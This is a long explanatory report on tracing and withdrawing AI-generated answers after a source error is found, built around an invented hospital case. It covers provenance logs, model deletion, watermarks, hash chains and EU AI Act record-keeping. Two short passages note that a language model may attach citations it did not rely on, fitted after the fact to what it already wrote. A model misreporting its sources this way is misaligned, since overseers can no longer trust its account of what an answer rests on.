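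ChatGPT might have known about the retractions but left them out because its task was to judge quality. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* therefore asked three open models directly whether 161 high-profile articles had been retracted, giving them each article's title and abstract. Journals had retracted all 161 at least nine months before the models' training data ended, but the models recognised only 12 to 18% of them as retracted.

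All three recognised the same 14 articles, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so training had left some trace of the retractions. But the detailed reasons they gave were usually wrong. Google's Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data, while according to the journal's notice the paper had misreported its materials, measurements and data processing. The models also could not judge from a paper's content whether it was sound. When the researcher asked whether published articles contained clear errors, the models reported errors in 58% to almost 100% of the articles, depending on the model and journal.

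These models had probably trained on both the papers and the notices. Neither study tests the stronger correction of removing a paper from the training data. An operator who can't retrain would be safer putting the retraction status in the model's input. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that a system can't discount retracted evidence if its context doesn't indicate the retraction.

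### Why tracing needs the old model

Even a perfect correction would not solve the hospital's problem, because the old answers came from the old weights. If the safety officer runs the removal test on the corrected model, she learns only what that model relies on.

On day 12, before guideline A was in the index, the old model gave a limit of 40 mg. The retrained model's answer to the same question does not establish whether that figure came from guideline A. If the retrained model answers "20 mg", the old model might have learned its figure from guideline A or from a textbook that the developer removed at the same time, or it might have doubled a figure from another page. If the retrained model still answers "40 mg", the old answer may still have rested on guideline A, because the new model could have learned the limit from a copy.

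Tracing therefore depends on material from before the correction. The developer has to keep the old checkpoint and a data manifest (a list of the exact documents and versions in the training run), and the hospital has to keep its logs. If the hospital rents the model and the developer deletes the old checkpoint, the hospital can still search its logs and stored answers, but it can't test those answers against the old model.

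SISA comes closest to an exception. When the developer deletes a submodel and leaves the others untouched, any difference between the old and new models' probabilities comes from the deleted submodel alone. Suppose a model averages the probabilities from ten submodels and has only two possible answers, "20 mg" and "40 mg". Submodel 4, which trained on guideline A, gives "40 mg" a probability of 0.98, and the other nine give it 0.46 on average. The combined probability is 0.51, so the model prefers "40 mg". Without submodel 4, the probability falls to 0.46, so the model prefers "20 mg".

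This comparison gives a clean result for shard 4 as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of guideline A because the shard also contains many other documents. Copies of guideline A in other shards would hide its effect, just as duplicate passages do in a model's input. The comparison also requires the old submodel, so the developer has to keep it or run the tests before deleting it.

### When the old model has to go

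The law may forbid the developer to keep the old checkpoint. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to require companies to delete models built from unlawfully obtained or used data. In 2019 it ordered the data firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy any work product, including algorithms, "that originated, in whole or in part" from personal information taken from Facebook users. It later issued similar orders against the photo-storage company Everalbum, the owner of a children's weight-loss app, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, among others.

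Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. It requires a company to delete a model if any of the model's training data was unlawful, even if that data had nothing to do with what the model does. Read literally, the wording also covers a model that the company has fine-tuned, edited or put through approximate unlearning, because its weights still originate in part from that data.

Deleting the model as well as the data makes sense because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. Researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT. A model can also be used to infer private facts about people, including some whose records were not in the training data. Locking a checkpoint away prevents ordinary use, but the company still has whatever the weights have memorised.

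The objection is weak for guideline A, however, because a wrong number in a published guideline is a factual error, whereas the orders Wilf-Townsend describes concern unlawful data. Even when data was unlawful, the FTC hasn't always required companies to delete their models. In its 2023 case over children's voice recordings from Amazon's Alexa, it restricted the future use of recordings for training but let Amazon keep its existing models. When Wilf-Townsend wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion as a remedy, and no statute or regulation specifically addressed it.

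If a company must delete a model because its training data was unlawful, it should first score the stored outputs and save the results, if the law allows it the time. Once it deletes the model, it loses its best means of finding the affected outputs. The FTC's order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible", but that exception doesn't obviously cover a copy kept for audit. A company negotiating a settlement could ask to keep a sealed copy until a fixed deletion date. It should also ask whether the order covers outputs. Wilf-Townsend notes that the broad phrase "work product" could include more than models, although the orders have focused on models in practice.

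His proposed reform would depend on evidence about the old model. He wants courts to weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the availability of narrower remedies. He points out that traditional disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's gains, requires a causal link between the gains and the wrong. To show how much the unlawful data contributed to a model's value, the parties may need to test the model before anyone deletes it.

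### Replaying old inputs through the new model

One shortcut is to replay the 10,000 logged inputs through the retrained model and withdraw every answer that differs. This needs no old checkpoint or estimate of influence, but it also withdraws answers that changed for reasons unrelated to the error.

Churn is the share of inputs whose output changes between the old model and the new one. If $y_i$ is the stored output for input $i$, $y_i'$ is the new model's output and $n$ is the number of inputs, then

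$$\text{churn}=\frac{\#\{i:y_i'\neq y_i\}}{n}.$$

Churn is the share of inputs for which the retrained model gives a different answer from the old model. The noise floor is the share for which the old model gives a different answer when it runs again with nothing changed. Suppose the old model, run a second time, changes its answers to 1,200 of 10,000 inputs because its software picks tokens at random, and the retrained model gives different answers to 1,500. The noise floor is 12% and the churn is 15%.

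The models do differ, because chance alone would move the gap between the two counts by roughly 50, and the gap is 300. But the count doesn't show which of the 1,500 answers on the safety officer's list changed because of that difference, since resampling alone could have produced a list of 1,200.

The extra changes are also not all due to the correction, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Achille and colleagues warn that these differences can be large enough to disrupt systems that depend on the model. To measure the effect of retraining alone, the developer would have to retrain again with guideline A left in. If that retraining changed 1,450 answers, removing the guideline would account for a net increase of only about 50.

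The list can also omit answers that should be withdrawn. Suppose 100 of the stored answers were based on guideline A, and the retrained model repeats 40 of them because it learned the same limit from textbooks. Replay flags the other 60. The hospital would then withdraw 1,500 answers, of which 60 (4%) are bad, and leave 40 bad answers in place.

Comparing claims instead of wording would help a lot, because most of the 1,200 changes might be new phrasings of the same advice, which a program that compared only doses would ignore. If both models expose their probabilities, the comparison of old and new weights described earlier also avoids random token choice. A change from "40 mg" to "20 mg" would then be a good reason to review an answer early, though an unchanged dose would still not be a reason to skip the review.

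Noise can be higher in a system that stores notes as well as answering questions. *MemShift* loaded the records of three synthetic people into the memory system Mem0 twice, with identical requests, and between 21.5% and 23.6% of Mem0's answers changed. An operator who compared a corrected version of such a system with its predecessor could therefore see about a fifth of the answers change even if the correction had no effect.

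### What deterministic inference would repair

Operators can reduce the noise by making the model always choose its most likely token, a setting known as temperature 0, but some variation may remain. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A busy server may group requests differently each time, which can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

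Deterministic inference fixes the order of the calculations, so that the same weights, input, settings and software always give the same output. In the invented case, the noise floor would fall from 1,200 answers to zero, and every difference between the old and retrained models' answers would come from their weights. But the developer still couldn't tell whether a difference came from removing guideline A or from ordinary variation between training runs. The 40 bad answers that the new model repeats would also still look unchanged.

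The greater benefit is for tests on the old checkpoint. If the hospital reruns a logged input and gets the stored answer back word for word, it has good evidence that the log contains everything that affected the answer. It can then attribute any change in a removal test to the removal. A mismatch would reveal a gap in the log, such as a missing document or a wrong version number. If the software chose tokens at random, this works only if it also saved the random seed, the number from which it generated those choices. Switching to deterministic inference now can't recover unsaved seeds.

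### Stored notes after a change of model

A new model often takes over notes its predecessor wrote. *MemShift* tests this with a purpose-built memory of 48 items about a synthetic person. Of these, 42 are facts a model can read from records, such as an employer. The other six require a calculation based on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with a minimum number of one-off meetings in recent weeks.

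Each item in this memory has a key that includes the model that wrote it. When the researchers changed the model, the keys no longer matched, and the new model rederived every item from the same records. The facts about the person had not changed, so ideally every correct item would have stayed correct.

Most answers that had been right stayed right when the researchers switched to a model of the same size, a larger one and a smaller one. The share was at least 97% in the version of the memory that corrects items by exact calculation where it can. When the new model worked without that help, 41 of 2,446 items failed, and 32 of those 41 needed a calculation. The researchers also tried five other replacement models, and four of these lost more right answers than any of the first three had. Three of the four failed the researchers' test for acceptable losses, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, lost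 5.2% of the answers that had been right.

In the same-size switch, 91 items went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The researchers could tell which were which because they had invented the person and knew the correct values. A hospital that saw 102 notes change would have to check them against patients' records. The results suggest starting with notes that combine many records, such as a list of patients above the dose limit, and using ordinary software to calculate those where possible.

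A memory without such keys keeps the old notes when the model changes. The retrained model then receives "patient's limit is 40 mg" in its input and may repeat it, although it never learned the limit from guideline A. If the system stored the model version with each note, the operator can at least list every note the faulty model wrote.

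## What has to be recorded when an output is produced?

Answers, like stored notes, need a record that includes the model version that wrote them and several other fields. The software has to save most of these fields during the run, because the hospital may have replaced the guideline, the instruction and the model by the time somebody finds the error. An output's provenance record is the stored account of what produced it.

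### The fields of the record

| Field | What to store | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output identifier | A unique number and the exact text of the answer | Which run produced this sentence in a letter? |
| Time and recipient | The start and end of the run, and who received the answer | Was the pharmacy's instruction in force, and whom should the hospital warn? |
| Checkpoint | The exact version of the weights | Which model should a removal test use? |
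| Full prompt | The input as sent, with the version of the standing instruction | Did a correction reach this run? |
| Retrieved passages | The source, position and content hash of each passage | Did the model receive guideline A's dose limit, and in what wording? |
| Index version | The state of the index when the search ran | Could the search have found guideline A at all? |
| Tool results | Each request to another program, and its reply | Did the wrong number come from a guideline or from a calculator? |
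| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and software version | If a rerun gives a different answer, does the difference mean anything? |
| Human edits | Each change, with its author and time | Did the model write the wrong dose, or did the doctor? |

The record needs a content hash for each passage as well as its name. A hash function turns a text into a short string, and changing even one character of the text gives a different string. If the publisher revises page 12 of guideline A and the hospital loads the new page under the old name, the names in two records will match but the hashes will differ. The hospital can't recover the old wording from a hash, so it also has to archive each version of a passage.

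The checkpoint field needs to give the exact version, because a provider can change a model's weights while keeping the same product name. Stored notes are recorded in the same way as passages. The record of a cached answer points to the run that first produced it.

The record should include any edits people make after the model has finished. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people delegate, supervise and repair. For example, a doctor might correct a dose from 40 mg to 20 mg before signing a letter, or wrongly change 20 mg to 40 mg. Without a record of the edits, the safety officer can't tell whether the dose in the signed letter came from the model or the doctor.

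Here is an invented record for an answer that the hospital's assistant gave on day 41, with the hashes shortened.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Output identifier | ans-004512 |
| Output text | "The daily limit is 40 mg. Take it with food. Check kidney function after a week." |
| Time | Day 41, 09:12:07 to 09:12:11 |
| Recipient | Dr K., ward 3 |
| Checkpoint | Version 2.1, hash 7be1 |
| Full prompt | Archived under hash 51c0, with standing instruction version 6 |
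| Retrieved passages | Guideline A, page 12, hash 9f3a; guideline B, page 4, hash c27d; leaflet D, page 1, hash 08e5 |
| Index version | 118, in use since day 38 |
| Tool results | Patient file, read at 09:12:08: kidney function normal |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 88213, inference software 4.2 |
| Human edits | 09:20: Dr K. deleted the last sentence and pasted the rest into discharge letter 5512 |

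When the publisher withdraws guideline A, the safety officer can search all the records for hash 9f3a and find this answer. She can also rule out the pharmacy's dose instruction as an influence, because the pharmacy added it in version 7, on day 60. She can't tell from the record alone whether guideline A caused the figure of 40 mg, but the record holds what she would need to test this if the developer has kept the checkpoint.

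Storage is rarely the obstacle. Five passages of 100 tokens each take up roughly 2.5 kilobytes, so the passages for all 10,000 answers would take up about 25 megabytes, even if the hospital saved a separate copy for each answer.

People usually notice a gap in a record only when they need the missing field. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) proposes checking for gaps before the system accepts a text. In that design, ordinary software rejects any AI-written statement that lacks a model version, a prompt version, identifiers for the retrieved documents or a record of any human edits.

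Such a gate can also block good work. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a software layer that records which policies and facts AI agents rely on. One of its rules blocked a decision when a required kind of source was missing. On the first test cases from outside the setting where Salas wrote the rule, it blocked every incomplete case but also every complete one. A hospital might do better to release the answer, mark its record as incomplete and have someone look into the gap the same day.

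### Mapping the record onto W3C PROV

The hospital, the developer and an outside auditor probably all use different software, so tracing an output across their systems requires a shared vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published one in 2013, called the PROV data model. It describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, so the word is broader here than in "AI agent".

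| Part of the record | PROV type | How it connects |
|---|---|---|
| The model run, with its times and sampling settings | Activity | It generated the answer |
| Checkpoint, prompt, passages and tool results | Entities | The run used them |
| Index version 118 | Entity | The search, a separate activity, used it |
| Answer ans-004512 | Entity | Dr K.'s editing used it |
| Dr K.'s editing | Activity | It generated the letter |
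| Discharge letter 5512 | Entity | It derives from the answer |
| Dr K. and the pharmacy | Agents | One is responsible for the edit, the other for the standing instruction |

These connections help with withdrawal mainly because they form chains. For example, one run of the assistant used guideline A to generate the summary in May, and a later run used that summary to generate an answer. Software can follow the chain from the guideline to the answer and on to any letter based on it.

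PROV also distinguishes "used" from "derived from". Under the standard, an activity may use one entity and generate another without the second deriving from the first. Logging software can therefore record "used" automatically, but recording "derived from" requires further evidence. The survey of agent traces by Wang and colleagues, which builds on PROV, similarly records only a "candidate" link when content could have flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has established that the source supports the claim.

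Wang and colleagues also give each relation an attribute for its origin, meaning how it came to be recorded. The hospital should do the same, because how much trust a link deserves depends on whether the retrieval software logged it, a removal test suggested it or the model wrote it about its own answer. The accuracy of links written by the model needs to be measured before anyone relies on them.

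When the publisher withdraws guideline A, the hospital can use PROV to mark the guideline's passages as invalidated from that moment without deleting their history. Under PROV's rules, no activity can use an entity after its invalidation. If a later record shows a run using one of those passages, either a copy has stayed in circulation or the record is wrong, and both possibilities are worth investigating.

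### Records for single claims

The answer from day 41 makes three claims, and the loss of guideline A affects only the first. If there were only one record for the whole answer, the safety officer would have to reread every sentence or withdraw sound advice about food along with the wrong dose.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Conflicted Records* that a single AI-written entry can contain both a well-supported fact and an invented one, so a pass or fail for the whole entry is too coarse. Their basic unit, the AtomicClaim, is one assertion about one stretch of text. It has a stable identifier, the words concerned, a category such as "factual", a confidence score and, optionally, the identifiers of source passages. Later decisions refer to the identifier, so software can trace a deletion instruction back to the exact words without running a model again.

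For the hospital, the claims might look like this.

| Claim | Words in the answer | Candidate sources |
|---|---|---|
| ans-004512-c1 | "The daily limit is 40 mg." | Guidelines A and B |
| ans-004512-c2 | "Take it with food." | Leaflet D |
| ans-004512-c3 | "Check kidney function after a week." | Guideline B |

Subasi and Chudziak allow a claim's text to be verbatim or compressed. The hospital needs the verbatim text and its position in the answer, because searching a discharge letter for a paraphrase won't find the claim. The edit history then shows that Dr K. deleted claim c3 and that c1 is still in letter 5512.

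Claim records can contradict each other. In Subasi and Chudziak's system, one model generates arguments for removing or rewording parts of a text, another generates arguments for keeping parts, and three more vote. A simple check confirms that every claim the vote upholds has an instruction attached. That check can pass even when the verdict contains instructions both to keep and to remove the same words, so a second check compares the words. On 36 items about disability stereotypes, the second check rejected 44.4% of the verdicts when the two opposing models had one round each and 16.7% when they could respond to each other over several rounds. The sample is small, but the hospital's software should still check for overlapping claims with opposite statuses, which is easy to do.

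Moghaddam's argument graphs also record the steps between claims. A graph has separate nodes for claims, rules, evidence and assumptions, and for the inferences that connect smaller claims to larger ones. In the earlier example of a patient with weak kidneys, the recommended 20 mg would rest on two smaller claims, one from guideline A and one from kidney table C, so following the links forward from guideline A would lead to the recommendation.

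Before a graph enters the official file, Moghaddam's software checks that every claim either cites at least one piece of permitted evidence or is labeled as an assumption that a person must approve. If a claim fails, the model or a person revises it and the check runs again. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not measured its performance.

However, the check requires only one source per claim, and withdrawal requires a record of all of them. Sending a draft back until it has a pointer may even encourage the model to add citations chosen to fit what it has already written. Moghaddam concedes that linking claims to evidence doesn't guarantee that they are correct or complete. The hospital should therefore keep the full list of passages retrieved for the run as well as the shorter list for each claim.

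### Records that travel with the output

These records are all in the hospital's log, but the answer may end up in another clinic's files. If that clinic finds a doubtful dose in a letter, it needs a way to find the matching record. The simplest way is to print the output identifier next to the text, though people will often leave it out when they copy the text.

A more robust option is a manifest, a signed file that records details of an output's origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards group, defines a format for manifests. In C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the manifest for an AI output identifies the output as machine-made and links to a separate manifest for the model. It can also include the prompt as an "ingredient" and list other inputs, the time and the software environment. The manifest contains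 a hash of the output and is digitally signed, so anyone can check who signed it and whether the output has changed since.

Images and videos can hold the manifest inside the file. C2PA recommends a separate "sidecar" file for datasets in text or binary files, and a manifest is similarly hard to embed in a plain-text answer. A sidecar is easy to lose, for example when a doctor copies one sentence of the answer into an email. The hospital should also be cautious about putting the prompt in a manifest, since it may contain information about the patient that everyone who receives the file could read. An output identifier and a hash of the prompt would let the hospital find the full record without disclosing it.

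A signal in an output's wording can survive copying. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, developed such a signal for systems where several AI agents write parts of one text. Each agent has a secret key. As the agent writes, software slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. An auditor who has all the keys slides a window of 64 tokens along the text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits, and marks a boundary where the best fit changes.

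With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made almost no difference. In a separate test that gave the software the true boundaries, accuracy fell by 0.6% when only three quarters of the text remained. It fell by 2.4% after translation into French and back, 5.3% after translation into Chinese and back, and 5.6% when text without a signal replaced a tenth of the segments. Nian and colleagues did not test deliberate removal or forgery.

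The signal identifies the model that wrote an answer, but not the evidence the answer relied on. If one assistant wrote all 10,000 answers, every answer carries the same pattern, whether or not it relied on guideline A. An operator could give each model version its own key to recognise paragraphs from a faulty version, although Nian and colleagues tried no more than 14 keys at once. Short texts are also harder to identify, since accuracy was lower with windows of 16 tokens than with 64, and a line such as "40 mg daily" has fewer than 16. The operator must also control how the model picks its tokens, which a hospital that rents a closed model usually doesn't.

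| What happens | Log at the hospital | C2PA manifest | Signal in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file goes to another clinic | Stays behind | Survives if embedded, or if the sidecar goes too | Survives |
| Someone copies a paragraph into an email | Stays behind, and only a text search can match the paragraph | Lost | Survives if the paragraph is long enough |
| Someone rewrites part of the text | Still holds the original | No longer matches the text | Weakens as the rewriting grows |
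| The hospital deletes its logs | Lost | Survives | Survives if someone keeps the keys |
| **What it can identify** | Everything the software recorded | Whatever the signer included | The agent that wrote the text |

In a test by Nian and colleagues, the signal was a poor substitute for a log. They asked a model to find the agent responsible for the failure in transcripts of failed runs. The model was right 33 to 54% of the time when the transcripts included the agents' names, 22 to 24% with only the signals, and at most 4% with neither.

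### Making changes to the record visible

After a patient comes to harm, somebody may want to change the record. An employee could alter the stored answer from 40 mg to 20 mg, or delete the entry for guideline A. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so that

$$h_i=H(r_i\,\|\,h_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is record number $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the two are joined together. If someone alters record 4,512, its hash changes. The hash stored with record 4,513 then no longer fits, and neither does any later one.

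An employee with full access could recalculate every hash after changing a record. To detect this, the hospital can send the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, at the end of each day. The recalculated chain would then not match the auditor's copy. Changes to a day's records made before that day's hash is sent would still go undetected, so a busy system may need to send hashes more often.

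Few developers of AI agents seem to keep records that are protected against tampering. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing and found that few reported such records.

Even an unbroken chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. If faulty software logged guideline B when the model had received guideline A, the chain preserves the mistake. It also can't reveal a run that the software never logged, although numbering the runs separately, for instance on the server that hosts the model, would expose the gap. Salas acknowledges this limit in MATRIX, which keeps an append-only log. A model decides which of the retrieved policies apply, and the software checks only that those policies were among the search results, so if the model picks the wrong one, the error goes into the log. A C2PA signature likewise confirms who vouched for a manifest, but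 not whether its contents are right.

### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it.

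Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The database and matching input are similar to the hospital's index version and retrieved passages, but the article does not list such fields for other systems. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide from aai-institute, interprets the general wording more broadly. It links the duty to spot risks to logs of each model run, unique identifiers for datasets and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how a model was produced. These are sensible practices, but the text of the law does not spell them out.

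Two further articles set how long the logs must be kept. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the matching rule for deployers, such as the hospital. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls, so if the company that hosts the assistant holds the prompts, the hospital should secure access to them by contract.

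None of these duties applies yet. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that the rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations in the member states, which had made compliance harder than expected. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's updated *Article 12* page, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. If the hospital's assistant counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the later date probably applies.

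Six months is short for this purpose, because a discharge letter can stay in a patient's file for years. If the publisher withdraws guideline A eight months after an answer, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period will have the letter but no record of what produced it.

### Keeping records about patients

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts longer retention. Under the data-minimisation rule in Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The article also lets organisations keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats the AI Act's six months as a baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. To keep them longer, the hospital would need a stated purpose. Finding unsafe advice that is still in patients'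 files is a strong one, but it doesn't justify keeping everything in the prompt for that long.

The hospital can reduce the conflict by splitting the record in two. It could keep the checkpoint, index version, settings and guideline passages, which contain nothing about the patient, for as long as the answer remains in use. The question, tool results, answer and edits often contain patient details, so it could move them to a restricted store with a shorter retention limit. The output identifier would still connect the first part to a patient's letter, so the GDPR would still apply to that part, but leaking it would do much less harm.

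If the second group were deleted, the safety officer could still list every answer whose input contained guideline A, but she could no longer rerun the question without the guideline. She would have to review all 1,500 answers in the earlier example because she could not narrow them down by testing.

Erasing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the hospital can put only a hash of each record in the chain and store the text elsewhere. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact. A plain hash is risky for short records, because someone could hash every likely combination of patient and dose until one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it, and deleting that number together with the text.

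Deleting a model's inputs to protect privacy can make its outputs harder to check and correct. In October 2024, Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported on Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model that sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. The company Nabla had built a tool on Whisper that turned medical consultations into notes, and more than 30,000 clinicians were using it. Nabla deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Recordings of consultations are among the most sensitive personal data, but without the audio nobody could compare a note with what the patient had said or run the recording through a better model.

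Nabla told the Associated Press that clinicians had to review and approve each note. That check works best straight after the consultation, while the doctor still remembers it. If someone finds a fault in the model a year later, the doctor's memory won't help much with a note about one patient among hundreds. Keeping the audio in a restricted store for a fixed period after the doctor signs the note would mean holding sensitive data for longer, but during that period somebody could still check the note against the recording.

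## How is the set of outputs to withdraw worked out?

With good records, the safety officer can list every answer whose input contained guideline A. But some of those answers didn't use the guideline, and the list misses answers that relied on it through a stored summary. She needs a withdrawal set, meaning the outputs to withdraw, correct or review. Computer scientists solved a simpler version of this problem decades ago, for programs that store a reason with every conclusion.

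### Cancelling a premise

A truth maintenance system stores a justification for each of a program's beliefs, listing the beliefs the program used to reach it. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, showed how such a system can update the beliefs step by step when somebody retracts a premise, and a 1979 journal paper developed the method. If a belief's justification fails, the system looks for another that still holds. It drops the belief only if it finds none, and then checks the beliefs that depended on it.

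De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, avoided most of that search by storing with each belief the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. When an assumption is withdrawn, the system only has to cross out each set that contains it. Choudhary later asked a language model to write support sets of this kind.

The same problem arises in databases when a row is deleted from one of the tables used to compute another. Choudhary cites two solutions: delete-and-rederive, which Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian introduced in 1993, and provenance semirings, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced in 2007. Four items from the hospital show how these solutions work.

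| Item | What produced it | Support sets | As an expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: "The daily limit is 40 mg" | Guideline A, or guideline B | {A}, {B} | $A+B$ |
| Answer 2: "Give 20 mg, because the kidneys are weak" | Answer 1 together with kidney table C | {A, C}, {B, C} | $AC+BC$ |
| Summary written in May | Guideline A | {A} | $A$ |
| Answer 3: "No more than 280 mg a week" | The summary | {A} | $A$ |

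When the publisher withdraws guideline A, delete-and-rederive goes through these steps:

1. Delete guideline A and everything that the links connect to it, which is all four items.
2. Restore any item that the remaining sources can still produce. Answer 1 comes back because of guideline B.
3. Repeat the search with the restored items included. Answer 2 comes back because answer 1 and table C are both available.
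4. Stop when nothing more comes back. The summary and answer 3 stay deleted.

Deleting everything first guards against circular support. Suppose the assistant wrote a note from the May summary, then used that note as a source when it rewrote the summary in June. If the software checked each item in turn for any remaining source, it would keep both because each is a source for the other. Once both are deleted, neither can be used as a reason to restore the other.

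Provenance semirings give the same result by algebra. Each source is a variable, multiplication joins sources that an item needs together, and addition joins alternatives. Setting $A=0$ turns the four expressions into $B$, $BC$, $0$ and $0$, and the items whose expressions become $0$ have lost their support.

This calculation is quick. The reverse problem, finding the fewest source statements to delete so that a given item loses all its support, can be much harder. Choudhary notes that it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The hospital doesn't have to solve it, because it already knows which guideline is wrong.

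### What a language model doesn't supply

De Kleer's design has two components, a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. This works because the problem solver applies explicit rules and can output the premises of each step. A language model doesn't produce a record of which parts of its input it used.

According to Choudhary, the older methods assume that the recorded premises caused the conclusion and that running the producer again would give the same conclusion. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, which can add citations to justify an answer it produced without them and can give different answers on different runs.

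An operator can treat everything in the input as a premise of the answer. Ordinary software can log this, but the withdrawal set will be too large. Alternatively, the operator can have the model list the premises each answer relied on, called its support set. This makes the withdrawal set smaller but may miss answers that depended on the faulty source.

### Choosing among 490 answers

Guideline A's wrong dose limit is on page 12. Suppose the hospital finds from its logs that 400 of its 10,000 answers had this page in their input. Of the 240 that cited the guideline, 200 depended on it, as did 40 of the 160 that didn't cite it. Another 90 answers didn't have page 12 in their input but had the summary that the assistant wrote from it in May, and 60 of these depended on the summary. The hospital should therefore withdraw 300 of the 490 candidates.

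Here precision is the share of withdrawn answers that depended on the guideline, and recall is the share of the 300 dependent answers that the hospital withdraws.

| Rule for withdrawing | Withdrawn | Precision | Recall | Withdrawn needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer cites guideline A | 240 | 200/240 = 83% | 200/300 = 67% | 40 | 100 |
| Page 12 was in the input | 400 | 240/400 = 60% | 240/300 = 80% | 160 | 60 |
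| Page 12 or the summary was in the input | 490 | 300/490 = 61% | 300/300 = 100% | 190 | 0 |
| As above, but no support set is intact | 290 | 270/290 = 93% | 270/300 = 90% | 20 | 30 |

The last row is for a method that starts with all 490 candidates and clears each answer that still has an intact support set. The assumption is that this correctly clears 170 of the 190 unaffected answers and wrongly clears 30 of the 300 affected ones.

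The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose withdrawing a sound answer does 1 unit of harm and missing an affected one does $c$ units. Withdrawing all 490 answers then does 190 units of harm, and using support sets does $20+30c$, which is less only when $c$ is below about 5.7. Using citations does $40+100c$, which is worse than using support sets for any $c$.

A wrong dose in a patient's file is probably more than six times as harmful as an unnecessary review, so the hospital should review all 490 answers. Support sets would still help the safety officer decide where to start, because 93% of the 290 answers without an intact set are affected, compared with 15% of the 200 with one.

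In practice she wouldn't know these percentages, because nobody has marked which answers depended on the guideline. She could estimate the number of misses by having a pharmacist check a random 50 of the 200 cleared answers. If seven or eight of them depended on the guideline, that would suggest about 30 misses among the 200.

The 100% recall also covers only answers that the guideline affected through the assistant's input. The answer from day 12 came from the model's weights, so it isn't among the 490. If the index held a copy of page 12 that nobody had linked to guideline A, answers based on the copy would be missing too.

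Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate the loss from removing too much in a small example. An agent stores a completed piece of work for one project and an audit receipt for another, and a third project needs both. The receipt then turns out to be invalid. With the example's numbers, leaving the stored plan alone gives an expected loss of 1/4, resetting both records gives 1/8 because the agent sometimes repeats finished work, and correcting only the receipt gives zero.

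### Can a model write its own support sets?

The 90% recall for support sets is an invented figure, but Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, gives an idea of how accurate real support sets are. Claude Sonnet read the 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them retracted, and built a graph of 24,381 items. The graph contained 2,784 claims from the abstracts, 165 merges (judgements that two names mean the same thing), 59 summaries of related groups, and 21,373 links that followed from other items by fixed rules. Because the model had already written each item's support sets, software could work out in 1 to 21 milliseconds which items survived a withdrawal, without running the model again.

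Random variation between builds makes it hard to identify the effect of a deletion by rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions, though this method would seem simpler. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items and had no summary in common. Leaving out the 61 papers changed only 6,248 items, probably because the build without them could reuse saved model outputs wherever its prompts were unchanged. An operator with no saved outputs would see the effect of the deletion mixed with several times as much noise. Random variation causes the same problem when old inputs are replayed through a new model.

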